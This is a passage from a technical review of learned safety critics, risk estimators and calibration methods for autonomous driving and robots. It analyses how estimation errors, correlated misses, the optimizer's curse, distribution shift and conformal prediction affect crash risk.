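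Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances. A robot arm on a bench can meet these conditions, but a car that turns into an unfamiliar street may be unable to reach a familiar state, and stopping there could be dangerous. Neither Seo and colleagues' study nor Nakamura and colleagues' includes traffic or a vehicle that can brake.

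### Judging the next state or the action itself

Both latent filters predict the next state and then rate it. A state-only estimator can therefore compare actions if a model supplies the state each action leads to. Alternatively, a critic can take the action as an input and learn its effect directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) compares the two designs on a simulated four-legged robot.

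Their critics learn mainly from labels, as a classifier does, rather than from their own later estimates. Each training state's label records whether the robot stayed upright for the next $H$ steps. Five networks make predictions, and the combined estimate gives weight only to the most pessimistic ones. If the predicted safety drops too much, a formula changes the proposed action by the smallest amount that should correct this. The change is smaller when the networks disagree more, which is almost the reverse of UNISafe, which treats disagreement as danger.

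The state-only critic uses the simulator's standard equations of motion to predict the next state, while the state-action critic needs no such model. Ju and colleagues trained both on flat ground and tested them with random pushes, uneven ground and noise added to the actions. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| Test | Which critic kept the robot upright more often |
|---|---|
| Pushes, flat and uneven ground | state-action |
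| Occasional action noise | state-action, by a small margin |
| Frequent action noise | state-only |

The standard equations include neither the pushes nor the other random changes to the robot's dynamics. In one run on uneven ground, the model-based estimate of safety fell to about 0.5 while the estimate for the state that actually followed stayed close to 1, so the filter corrected actions that needed no correction. Ju and colleagues warn that the model-based estimate can also be too high and hide an imminent fall. The state-action critic avoids this error because it learns from what happened after each action. But it takes the action as a direct input, so its estimates are more sensitive to large, frequent noise in the actions.

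A car on an icy road could face the same problem. A state-only critic with a dry-road model would rate a predicted state in which the car has slowed as planned, although the real car is still sliding. A state-action critic would do better only if its training included slippery roads or its inputs revealed the ice. Ju and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they did not test cars.

With pushes stronger than in training, a horizon of 25 steps (0.5 s) worked best overall. A horizon of 50 steps made the critic harder to train and the filter too cautious, which reduced the robot's performance and sometimes its success rate. The list of settings gives a horizon of only 5 steps, so it is unclear which horizon the comparison of the two critics used.

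Some of the reported accuracy figures are also doubtful. On flat ground, the state-action critic warned of a fall 30 steps ahead, compared with 12 for SafeFall, an earlier predictor of falls in walking robots. Ju and colleagues report that the critic missed 8.0% of falls and raised false alarms in 7.4% of safe episodes, which would imply an accuracy of about 92%. But the same table gives an accuracy of 61.6%. Even if both error rates were shares of all episodes, the accuracy would be about 85%.

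## Theory: how an estimation error becomes an unsafe action

How often the vehicle crashes depends on both the estimator's error rates and what the vehicle does with the estimate. A small error can grow in several ways before it affects braking or steering. The examples below use invented numbers unless they cite a source.

### Rejecting a plan for a worse fallback

Suppose the vehicle carries out its plan unless the estimator raises an alarm, and otherwise carries out a fallback. For one decision,

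$$P(\text{crash})=P(\text{no alarm and the plan crashes})+P(\text{alarm})\,P(\text{fallback crashes}\mid\text{alarm}).$$

The formula assumes that the fallback replaces the plan completely, and it counts every crash equally, however severe. It holds for any estimator.

In this example, 100 of 10,000 proposed plans would crash, and the fallback is to brake to a stop. Braking comes too late in 20% of cases where the plan was dangerous and causes a crash in 1% of cases where the plan was safe, for example because the car behind runs into the ego vehicle. The alarm threshold decreases with each row below.

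| Dangerous plans caught | False alarms | Crashes without an alarm | Crashes during the fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 60 | 99 | 40 | 13.0 | 53.0 |
| 80 | 990 | 20 | 25.9 | 45.9 |
| 90 | 2,970 | 10 | 47.7 | 57.7 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0 | 119.0 | 119.0 |

Catching 90 dangerous plans instead of 80 prevents eight crashes, but the 1,980 extra false alarms cause about 20. A vehicle that brakes every time crashes more often than one with no estimator. The crash rate per fallback is misleading here because it falls from 2.4% to 1.6% between the third and fourth rows even though the total number of crashes rises. The rate falls because most of the added alarms are false, and braking is fairly safe in those cases.

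If the plan has crash probability $p$, the fallback in this example has a crash probability of $0.2p+0.01(1-p)$, so braking is safer when $p$ exceeds about 1.2%. With no car behind, needless braking might cause a crash in only 0.1% of cases. The break-even point then drops to about 0.12%, so the two situations need different thresholds.

The safety proof by Srinivasan and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that a safe action always exists. When SQRL found none in their experiments, its fallback typically steadied the robot but kept it from making progress for the rest of the attempt. This works well for a walking robot, but a car that stops in a motorway lane is still in danger.

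### Many decisions and correlated misses

Suppose that at each decision there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the proposed action is dangerous and the estimator passes it. At ten decisions a second, an hour contains 36,000 decisions. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{36{,}000}\approx 97\%.$$

Misses are correlated, because two decisions a tenth of a second apart concern almost the same scene and go through the same network. If the estimator fails to recognise a van with an unusual load, it will probably fail again at the next frame. The average is still 3.6 misses an hour, but they are bunched together. If they come in independent runs of 20, there are 0.18 runs an hour on average, and the chance of at least one miss in an hour falls to 16%.

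Correlation between errors makes an hour with a miss less likely, but makes it much more likely that a miss lasts long enough to matter. A vehicle at 15 m/s travels only 1.5 m during a single missed frame, and the estimator can still detect the hazard in the next one. A run of 20 missed frames lasts two seconds, during which the vehicle travels 30 m, more than the 18.75 m it needs to stop at 6 m/s². An estimator that misses a hazard in 10% of frames has a one in $10^{20}$ chance of missing it 20 times in a row if its errors are independent, but a 10% chance if the cause of the error persists throughout the run.

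Runs of misses also make an estimator harder to test. To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, an estimator must make about 30,000 independent decisions without a miss, which would take 50 minutes of driving. If misses come in runs of 20, the same evidence takes nearly 17 hours. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes a similar limit in training. A longer recording contains more information, but for the usual training losses the error bound doesn't shrink as each recording gets longer, because the samples within a recording depend on each other.

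### Small errors in a learned update

A safety critic learns by making its estimate for one step agree with its estimate for the next. Let $\Delta$ be the critic's error, its output minus the true discounted failure probability. Let $e$ be the residual, the amount by which its output differs from the right-hand side of its own update equation. Subtracting the true equation from the critic's gives

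$$\Delta(s,a)=e(s,a)+\gamma\,E\big[(1-C(s'))\,\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

The error at one step is therefore the residual plus the discounted error at the next step. If the residual is never larger than $\varepsilon$, in any state that the policy can reach, the errors add up to at most

$$\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the limit is 1, which for a probability is no limit at all.

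Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that an error of this size can occur. For example, a critic for a vehicle that never crashes could output 1 in every state. Its residual would be only $1-0.99\times1=0.01$, so it would almost satisfy its Bellman equation while rating every action as certain to fail.

Errors can also build up so that the critic underestimates danger. Suppose a crash is certain, and at every step the critic's estimate is 0.01 lower than the value implied by its estimate for the next step. For a crash 20 steps away, the correct discounted value is 0.82 and the critic gives 0.63. At 69 steps, or about seven seconds at ten decisions a second, the correct value is 0.50 and the critic gives roughly zero.

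These are worst cases, and residuals with mixed signs partly cancel, but the residual doesn't show which case applies. Fujimoto and colleagues compare a critic that is always 1 too high with one that is randomly 1 too high or too low. Both have the same absolute error, but at $\gamma=0.99$ the second has a residual 100 times as large. In their experiments with a million recorded steps from the policy being evaluated, the training method with the smallest residuals did not give the most accurate values.

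Missing data removes even this loose connection between the residual and the error. If the recordings contain a step into some state but nothing after it, the critic can assign any value to that state and adjust the earlier value to match, so the residual on the data is zero however large the error is. Driving data can easily have such gaps, for example where a safety driver took over just before the outcome became clear.

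Some filters check the critic while the system is running. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) switches to a safe policy when the critic's value for the proposed action falls below a threshold, and it adjusts when to switch based on prediction errors measured one step later. But it measures these errors against a value that includes the critic's own estimate for the new state, so an error shared by both steps largely cancels out.

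Another remedy is a safety margin. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) tightens the constraints to allow for learning errors. In its analysis, the margin is $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ times the error, where $\beta$ is a parameter of the safety function. At $\beta=0.9$ the multiplier is 19, so the margin is practical only if the learning error is small and its size is known.

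A short fixed horizon limits error growth better. *CC-AOS* (2026), a paper on choosing the best moment to stop a process, proves that without discounting the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step. The same argument applies to CollisionPro, whose 20 outputs forecast collisions up to two seconds ahead. If each output is within 0.01 of what the shorter forecast implies, the two-second forecast is off by at most 0.20.

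The bound grows when the vehicle chooses its actions by the critic's values. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a standard result that the loss in performance can be up to $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in the values. Together with the earlier bound, this gives $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 200 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is still 2, and limiting the increase in failure probability to 10% would require a residual below 0.0005 everywhere. With a bound this loose, a small residual can't prove safety, although the critic may still perform well.

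### Choosing among noisy estimates

When a planner compares several candidate actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk, that estimate tends to be too low, even if every estimate is right on average. This happens because a candidate is more likely to be picked when its error makes it look safer than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which discusses business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than estimated.

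The proof is short. Let $r_i$ be the true risks and $\hat r_i$ the estimates, let $w$ be the candidate with the lowest estimate and $b$ the one that is truly safest. Then

$$r_w-\hat r_w\;\ge\; r_b-\hat r_w\;\ge\; r_b-\hat r_b.$$

The first step holds because no candidate is safer than $b$, and the second because no candidate has a lower estimated risk than $w$. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side has mean zero, so on average the true risk of $w$ is at least as high as its estimated risk. The errors don't need to be Gaussian or independent.

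To estimate the size of the effect, suppose every candidate has a true risk of 5% and the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. (Gaussian errors can produce negative estimates, which a real probability output can't.) With ten candidates, the lowest error averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero, according to figures from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. With 30 candidates, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average at about two standard deviations below zero. The last column shows how often at least one candidate's estimate falls below a veto threshold of 2%.

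| Candidates | Average estimate for the winner | At least one estimate below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 7% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 19% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.9% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The winner's true risk is 5% in every row. Choosing it does no harm here because the alternatives are just as risky, but trusting its risk estimate is harmful. A veto designed to stop plans this risky almost never stops one if the planner can submit the plan with the lowest estimated risk out of 100.

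Choosing the plan with the lowest estimated risk raises the true risk when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the planner has one familiar candidate with a risk of 3%, which the estimator gets exactly right, and ten unusual ones with a risk of 8% and typical errors of 4 points. At least one unusual candidate gets an estimate below 3% about two-thirds of the time, so the average risk of the chosen plan is about 6.4%, more than double the risk with the familiar candidate alone.

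Clear differences between candidates reduce the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they recalculated the case of three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first printed, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. For driving plans with true risks of 3%, 5% and 7% and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the chosen plan would look on average about 1.1 points safer than it is.

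Selection also lowers the winner's estimate less when the candidates share errors. If the estimator misjudges the distance to a van, its risk estimates for all candidates that pass the van are probably wrong in the same direction. When three quarters of the error variance is common to all ten candidates in the example, the winner's average estimate is 3.5% instead of 1.9%. The common error remains, however, and can make all ten look safe at once.

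Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with prior knowledge. If true risks have a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, an estimate of 1.9% should be read as about 4.4%. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls this solution "rather straightforward", but Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions are supposed to come from. For a planner, they would have to come from outcomes in similar traffic, and there are few such outcomes for unusual candidates, which need the strongest correction.

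A critic can learn the same bias during training. Qi and colleagues show that taking the maximum over noisy values pushes the training target upwards, and that repeated updates can turn a slight bias into a large one. A critic that estimates reward then rates actions too highly. A critic that estimates danger, and assumes the policy will choose the safest next action, takes the minimum instead, so its risk estimates tend to be too low. By the formula above, a bias of one point per update could grow to 10 points at $\gamma=0.9$.

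### Errors that change which states the vehicle reaches

The analysis so far assumes fixed error probabilities, but using an estimator to choose actions also changes which states it has to evaluate. If it overestimates the safety of swerving because drivers in the training data rarely swerved, the planner starts to choose swerves, and the car reaches the edge of the road at angles that no recording contains.

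Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for a policy that learns to copy an expert. Assume that the policy chooses a different action from the expert with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step, in states that the expert visits. Assume also that each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step outside the lane. Over $T$ steps the chance of at least one mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake the policy may be in unfamiliar states and get everything wrong, which costs at most $T$. Hence

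$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 100 steps, the extra cost can be up to 10. Over 200 steps it can be up to 40.

The argument also applies to a planner that follows a risk estimator if a "mistake" means a wrong rating that changes the planner's action, and if correct ratings would have kept the vehicle in familiar states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the quadratic bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost does grow quadratically.

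They also prove a linear bound,

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon,$$

under two stronger assumptions. The error rate $\varepsilon$ must now hold in the states that the learned policy itself reaches. And a single mistake must cost at most $u$ if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u=2$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the extra cost is at most 0.2 over 100 steps and 0.4 over 200. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

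A crash happens only once, so the total cost can be set to 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Foster and colleagues give a general form of the first bound in which the range of the total cost replaces one factor of $T$. The crash probability therefore rises by at most $T\varepsilon$, or 10% in the example, even without training on the policy's own states. Such training still helps if mistakes are recoverable. If one mistake followed by competent driving raises the crash probability by at most 5 percentage points, the linear bound is 0.5%.

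Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation) to obtain a low error rate in the states the policy itself reaches. The current policy drives, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state reached, and the next policy trains on all the data collected so far. Their guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. It also requires some policy of the chosen type to be accurate on all the collected states together, since the best achievable error on them replaces $\varepsilon$. They tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where mistakes during training do no harm.

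*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) warns that unrestricted data collection could let an unsafe steering policy drive the car, so it allows only policies that pass a mathematical stability check. It tests this approach with a small vehicle on an indoor track. However, a risk estimator needs examples of dangerous actions and their outcomes, and a policy that passes such a check will supply few of them.

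Later theoretical results differ on how serious compounding errors are. Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic growth can disappear without extra driving by the learner. If the expert is deterministic, training with the logarithmic loss (which penalises a low probability for the expert's action) gives a bound that grows linearly with the length of the task. If the total cost also has a fixed range, the bound doesn't depend on the length at all. The proof assumes that the learner uses one set of parameters for all time steps and can represent the expert exactly. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the drop in performance did not grow with the length of the task.

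*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion for continuous actions such as steering angles. A learner can't match an exact angle in the strict sense that the earlier proofs require. The paper constructs systems in which disturbances die out on their own, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a simulation of one such system, doing nothing gave smaller errors in the long run than every learned policy. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

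Some exceptions matter for driving. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that choose randomly with probabilities that depend on the state, did better in the simulation. Simple copying also works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. All these results are about worst cases, so we can't use them to predict how much a particular planner will be affected. But they explain why *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats low error on recorded data as necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

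### When a wrong scale does no harm

Not every error changes the vehicle's behaviour. If the planner simply picks the candidate with the lowest estimate, and the estimates are $g(r_i)$ for some strictly increasing function $g$ of the true risks, then

$$r_i<r_j\quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(r_i)<g(r_j),$$

and the planner makes the same choice as it would with the true risks. A critic whose values are all too high by the same amount therefore ranks actions perfectly, despite its large error.

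The table shows three candidates under two such distortions. One estimator outputs the square root of the true risk, and the other outputs a quarter of it.

| Candidate | Progress | True risk | Square root | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m | 1% | 10% | 0.25% |
| B | 14 m | 4% | 20% | 1% |
| C | 16 m | 9% | 30% | 2.25% |

A planner that simply picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk chooses A whether it uses the true risks, the square-root estimates or the quartered ones. A planner that vetoes plans above 5% risk should allow A and B, but it rejects every plan with the square-root estimates and allows every plan with the quartered ones. A planner that subtracts one metre of progress for each percentage point of risk should choose B, which scores 10 with the true risks, against 9 for A and 7 for C. With the square-root estimates it chooses A, the most cautious plan, and with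 the quartered ones it chooses C, which has a true risk of 9%.

The distortion must also be the same for every candidate. If the estimator divides only C's risk by four, because its training data contained few similar plans, C's estimate drops to 2.25% and C ranks ahead of B. Rounding all small risks to zero is not a strictly increasing distortion, so it leaves those candidates tied.

Averaging after the distortion can also change how plans rank. Suppose one plan has a 20% risk whatever the other driver does, and another has a risk of either 0 or 50% with equal chance, which averages 25%. If the estimator takes the square root of the risk in each case and then averages, the first plan scores 0.45 and the second 0.35, so the riskier plan is rated safer.

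A veto can benefit from the same property if it compares the plan's estimated risk with that of the fallback instead of with a fixed threshold. The vehicle then brakes only when the plan's estimated risk is higher than that of braking, so a distortion shared by both estimates doesn't change the decision. But hard braking is rare in ordinary driving data, so the estimator may well distort the risk of braking differently from the risk of the plan.

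## Calibration when driving conditions change

A veto with a fixed risk threshold, or a planner that weighs risk against progress, needs predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies. Engineers can calibrate a predictor on held-out data, but the calibration holds only for driving that resembles those data. For instance, *CoSel*'s predictor gave a risk of 0.35 on new maps where the observed frequency was 0.24. The remedy for such errors depends on what has changed.

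### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be the scene together with the proposed plan, and let $y$ be 1 if danger follows and 0 otherwise. Their joint distribution splits in two ways,

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y),$$

and a shift can affect one factor while leaving its partner alone.

| What changes | Driving example | What stays the same | What a correction needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, $P(x)$ | more rain, a new city | how dangerous each kind of scene is | unlabelled recordings from the new conditions |
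| Base rate, $P(y)$ | staged emergencies, then ordinary traffic | what dangerous and safe cases look like | the new base rate |
| Link between scene and danger, $P(y\mid x)$ | drivers stop giving way to merging cars | possibly everything in an unlabelled recording | outcomes from the new conditions |

A change in the mix of inputs can spoil calibration even if each kind of scene is as dangerous as before. Suppose an estimator gives a manoeuvre a risk of 0.10 in any weather, while the true risk is 5% on dry roads and 25% on wet ones. If a quarter of the test drives are wet, the average true risk is 10% and the estimator looks calibrated. In a city where half the drives are wet, the average rises to 15%. An estimator that detected rain and gave 0.05 on dry roads and 0.25 on wet ones would have been right in both places. A simpler fix is to give the wet test drives more weight, which requires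 only knowing how often it rains in the new city.

No such repair exists when similar scenes start leading to different outcomes. Two motorways can look identical to the cameras, yet drivers on one open a gap for a merging car while drivers on the other close it. An estimator can detect this difference only from outcomes. The vehicle's sensors record some of these automatically, by tracking where everyone goes over the next few seconds. But they record outcomes only for the plans the vehicle carries out, so an estimator that wrongly vetoes a merge will collect little evidence of its mistake.

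Real changes in driving conditions usually combine several kinds of shift. A move from Boston to Singapore changes the buildings and the weather, but also which side of the road people drive on and how they drive. Using the estimator can itself cause a shift, which *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls "endogenous".

### Correcting for a different base rate

If only the base rate changes, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, Bayes' rule turns a calibrated probability $p$ into the corrected $p'$:

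$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

A score of 0.90, calibrated on simulated emergencies in which 50.4% of cases are positive, corresponds to a probability of about 0.44 in recordings where 8.09% of cases are positive. The score's odds are 9 to 1, and the base-rate odds fall from 1.016 in the simulations to 0.088 in the recordings, so the corrected odds are $9\times0.088/1.016=0.78$. By the same correction, a veto meant to act at a real risk of 10% should trigger at a score of 0.56.

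Both base rates come from the RiskMonitor tests by Xiong and colleagues. Running every simulated scenario equally often would have made 60.5% of the cases positive, so they adjusted the number of runs to bring the share close to half, at 50.4%. A score of 0.90 calibrated on the unadjusted set would correspond to a 0.34 probability of danger in the recordings. The arithmetic also assumes that dangerous cases look the same in both datasets, which is doubtful because the simulations show staged emergencies in rendered images and the recordings show ordinary traffic.

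Training can shift the base rate too. RiskMonitor's bagging raises the share of dangerous examples in each model copy's training data from about 8% to about 26%, and its loss weights then give the two classes nearly equal influence. With these two changes alone, an output of 0.5 on nuScenes should mean a risk of about 8%. The focal loss distorts the outputs further, and the formula doesn't correct for that.

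Engineers can sometimes estimate the new base rate without labels. An estimator with a recall of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10% that raises alarms on 12% of plans in new traffic implies

$$0.12=0.75\,\pi'+0.10\,(1-\pi'),$$

so $\pi'$ is about 3.1%. The result is fragile when danger is rare. If the false-alarm rate in the new traffic is really 11%, the same count of alarms implies 1.6%, and if it is 9%, it implies 4.5%.

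### How many cases a check needs

Checking a predicted risk requires counting how often the danger occurs. With $n$ independent rare events, the relative standard error of the count is about $1/\sqrt n$, so 100 events give about 10%, or a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 20%. Collecting 100 events takes 10,000 independent cases at a risk of 1%, and a million at a risk of 1 in 10,000. If driving produces one independent case every ten seconds, a million cases take about 2,800 hours. This checks only one predicted value in one set of conditions, so rain, night and a second city each require a separate count.

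The recordings used for RiskMonitor fall well short of this. They contain between 67 and 115 collision episodes per planner, enough to estimate the overall collision rate to within 9% to 12% if the episodes are independent. Dividing them equally among ten levels of predicted risk leaves about 7 to 12 episodes per level, and the relative error at each level rises to 30% to 40%. The collision labels also include near misses, which are far more common than crashes. A simulator could supply a million cases overnight, but the estimator would then be calibrated to the simulator.

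### Temperature scaling

Xiong and colleagues propose temperature scaling as an extension of RiskMonitor, together with gentler braking when the prediction is less confident. The method takes a finished network and a labelled set that the network did not train on. It converts each output $p$ to log-odds, divides by a number $T$, and converts back:

$$p_T=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

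A search then finds the $T$ that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on the labelled set. With $T=2$, an output of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.10 becomes 0.25, so a $T$ above 1 makes an overconfident network less confident. The order of the outputs doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same.

The fitted $T$ is only guaranteed to minimize the loss on that labelled set. A new city may need a different $T$, and finding it takes new labels. Temperature scaling also cannot correct for a wrong base rate, which requires adding a constant to the log-odds and so shifts every output. It only rescales the log-odds, so an output of 0.5, which has log-odds of zero, stays at 0.5 for any $T$. If RiskMonitor's outputs are too high because of its balanced training, Platt scaling would suit it better than temperature scaling alone because it fits both a multiplier and a constant.

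The *CoSel* figures show how much the choice of correction matters. Dividing the log-odds by 0.54 turns an output of 0.35 into the observed 0.24, and so does subtracting 0.53. But an output of 0.70 becomes 0.83 under the division and 0.58 under the subtraction. One measured point isn't enough to determine which correction is right, and a planner with a threshold of 0.6 would treat the 0.70 output differently depending on which one its developers picked.

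### Ensembles on unfamiliar roads

An ensemble of networks can give a warning during driving that conditions have changed. Kahn and colleagues and Seo and colleagues both treat disagreement between the networks as a sign of unfamiliar surroundings. Averaging the networks' forecasts guarantees only that, in any conditions, the Brier score of the average forecast is no worse than the average of the networks' Brier scores. Disagreement is not guaranteed to grow when the networks are wrong. They share an architecture and most of their data, so they may all assign the same low risk to an overturned lorry.

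Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, ran an early test of the idea on roads unlike those in training. Each network in their ensemble learned from a simulated expert driver and gives the likelihood $q_k(\tau\mid x)$ that the expert would drive trajectory $\tau$ in scene $x$. The measure of doubt is the variance of $\log q_k(\tau\mid x)$ across the networks. To choose a plan, one version maximises the average log-likelihood. A more cautious version maximises the lowest one,

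$$\tau^*=\arg\max_\tau\,\min_k\,\log q_k(\tau\mid x),$$

so a single sceptical network can rule a plan out.

All the training drives came from one town in the CARLA simulator. The test roads had turns at unusual angles, hills and roundabouts, none of which occur in that town. The table gives the share of runs that reached the destination without an infraction, out of 70, 40 and 50 runs per planner.

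| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, most optimistic network | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, most pessimistic network | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The standard errors reach 14 points on the turns, so the differences there could be due to chance. The gains from averaging or pessimism are clearer on hills and roundabouts. The optimistic version did poorly, which suggests that the benefit depends on how the planner uses disagreement between the networks, not just on having more of them. The best planner still failed in more than half of the roundabout runs. Filos and colleagues add a version that asks an expert to take over when the variance is high and learns from the response. Its success rate rose as the expert gave more demonstrations, which serve as new labels.

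Another test examined each method's uncertainty measure four seconds before a crash, using 50 crash scenes per method. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning sign, but a single network's likelihood was not. The main text gives no false-alarm rate for this test and does not convert the variance into a probability of crashing.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee that holds even if the underlying predictor is bad. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) applies the split version to a driving planner. The aim is to find a lower limit on clearance, the smallest gap between the ego vehicle and any other road user over the next four seconds.

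1. Fix the whole system, including how it generates, scores and selects trajectories.
2. Run it on $n$ held-out drives. For each, compute $S_j$, the predicted clearance of the selected trajectory minus the clearance it would really have had. If a drive contains several decisions, take the largest difference.
3. Sort the differences and let $\hat q$ be the one at position $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\eta)\rceil$, where $\eta$ is the permitted error rate.
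4. On a new drive, subtract $\hat q$ from the predicted clearance. The result is the certified clearance.

With 199 held-out drives and $\eta=0.1$, $\hat q$ is the 180th smallest difference. If $\hat q$ is 1.4 m, a plan with a predicted clearance of 2 m has a certified clearance of 0.6 m. The proof ranks the new drive's difference among the other 199. If the new drive comes from the same source as the others, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 200 places, so it is among the lowest 180 at least 90% of the time.

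Chang and Ahmed tested this with a rule-based planner on 300 drives from nuPlan, a public dataset of recorded driving. They compared clearance predicted from a single future with clearance averaged over the worst fraction of many sampled futures.

| Prediction | Correction $\hat q$ | Plans certified as free of contact |
|---|---|---|
| One predicted future | 1.43 m | 68.7% |
| Average of the worst sampled futures | 0.03 m | 87.3% |

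With every predictor tested, the real clearance was at least the certified clearance in 93.3% to 96.7% of held-out cases, above the 90% target. The calibration step therefore makes the certificate valid, and a better predictor makes it more useful. Real clearance is measured from the paths that other road users took in the recording, so the certificate relies on the assumption that they would not have reacted to a different plan.

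The guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, the system must not change after calibration, so retraining the planner or altering its fallback voids the guarantee until someone recalibrates the system. Second, the new drive must be exchangeable with the calibration drives, meaning that the order of the drives carries no information, so the guarantee does not cover a drive in a new city.

The guarantee is also only an average over all drives, which is a serious weakness even when conditions don't shift. Suppose 90 of 100 calibration drives are dry and 10 are rainy, and the predictor overestimates clearance more in every rainy drive than in any dry one. With a 90% target, $\hat q$ is the 91st smallest difference, which is the smallest of the rainy ones. New dry drives then always meet their certified clearance, but a new rainy drive has only a 1 in 11 chance of meeting it. The average is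 91%, which meets the target, but the failures are concentrated in the rain. In a city where it rains on half the drives, the average drops to 55%.

An average guarantee can hold even when the method fails on every rare danger. If 10 of 1,000 drives contain a serious hazard, a 90% guarantee permits 100 failures, which may include all 10 hazardous drives. A 90% certificate of "no contact" is also a weak guarantee in ordinary traffic. It limits wrongly certified collisions to 10% of drives, but an uncertified planner will usually collide far less often than that.

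The sample size also limits how small the error rate $\eta$ can be. An $\eta$ of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration drives. With fewer, $k$ exceeds $n$, the correction becomes infinite, and the system cannot certify anything.

For a veto, it is more useful to calibrate on dangerous cases alone. With 99 held-out dangerous plans, setting the alarm threshold at the tenth-lowest of their risk scores misses at most 10% of new dangerous plans on average. This guarantee still holds if the base rate of danger changes, because the calibration doesn't use safe plans. It fails if new dangerous plans differ from the held-out ones, and it doesn't limit false alarms. The method also requires finding the 99 dangerous plans first.

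*Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) uses conformalized quantile regression to forecast where other vehicles will go. A network predicts an upper and a lower limit, and the conformal step widens the range between them. A separate rule then adapts the warning threshold to the driving context. The coverage guarantee applies only to the forecasts, so it doesn't by itself limit how many warnings are missed or false.

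### Weighted, robust and adaptive versions

Weighted conformal prediction repairs the guarantee when only the inputs change. Each calibration drive receives a weight

$$w_i=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{old}}(x_i)},$$

and the correction becomes the smallest difference at which the accumulated weight reaches a share $1-\eta$ of the total, with the new drive's own weight included in that total. In the rain example, each of the 90 dry drives gets a weight of 0.56 and each of the 10 rainy ones a weight of 5. The correction moves up from the mildest rainy drive to the second worst. New rainy drives now meet their certified clearance 82% of the time, and the average in the rainier city returns to 91%.

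Weighting reduces the effective sample size. The 100 weighted drives carry about as much information as 36 unweighted ones, and the correction depends on which rainy drives are in the set. If the calibration set contains no snow, weighting cannot correct for snow. The guarantee also assumes that the weights are exact. A weather record provides exact weights for "rain" or "no rain", but another network would have to estimate them for camera images. Finally, the guarantee assumes that a given scene is as dangerous as before, so it does not hold if drivers in the new city behave differently.

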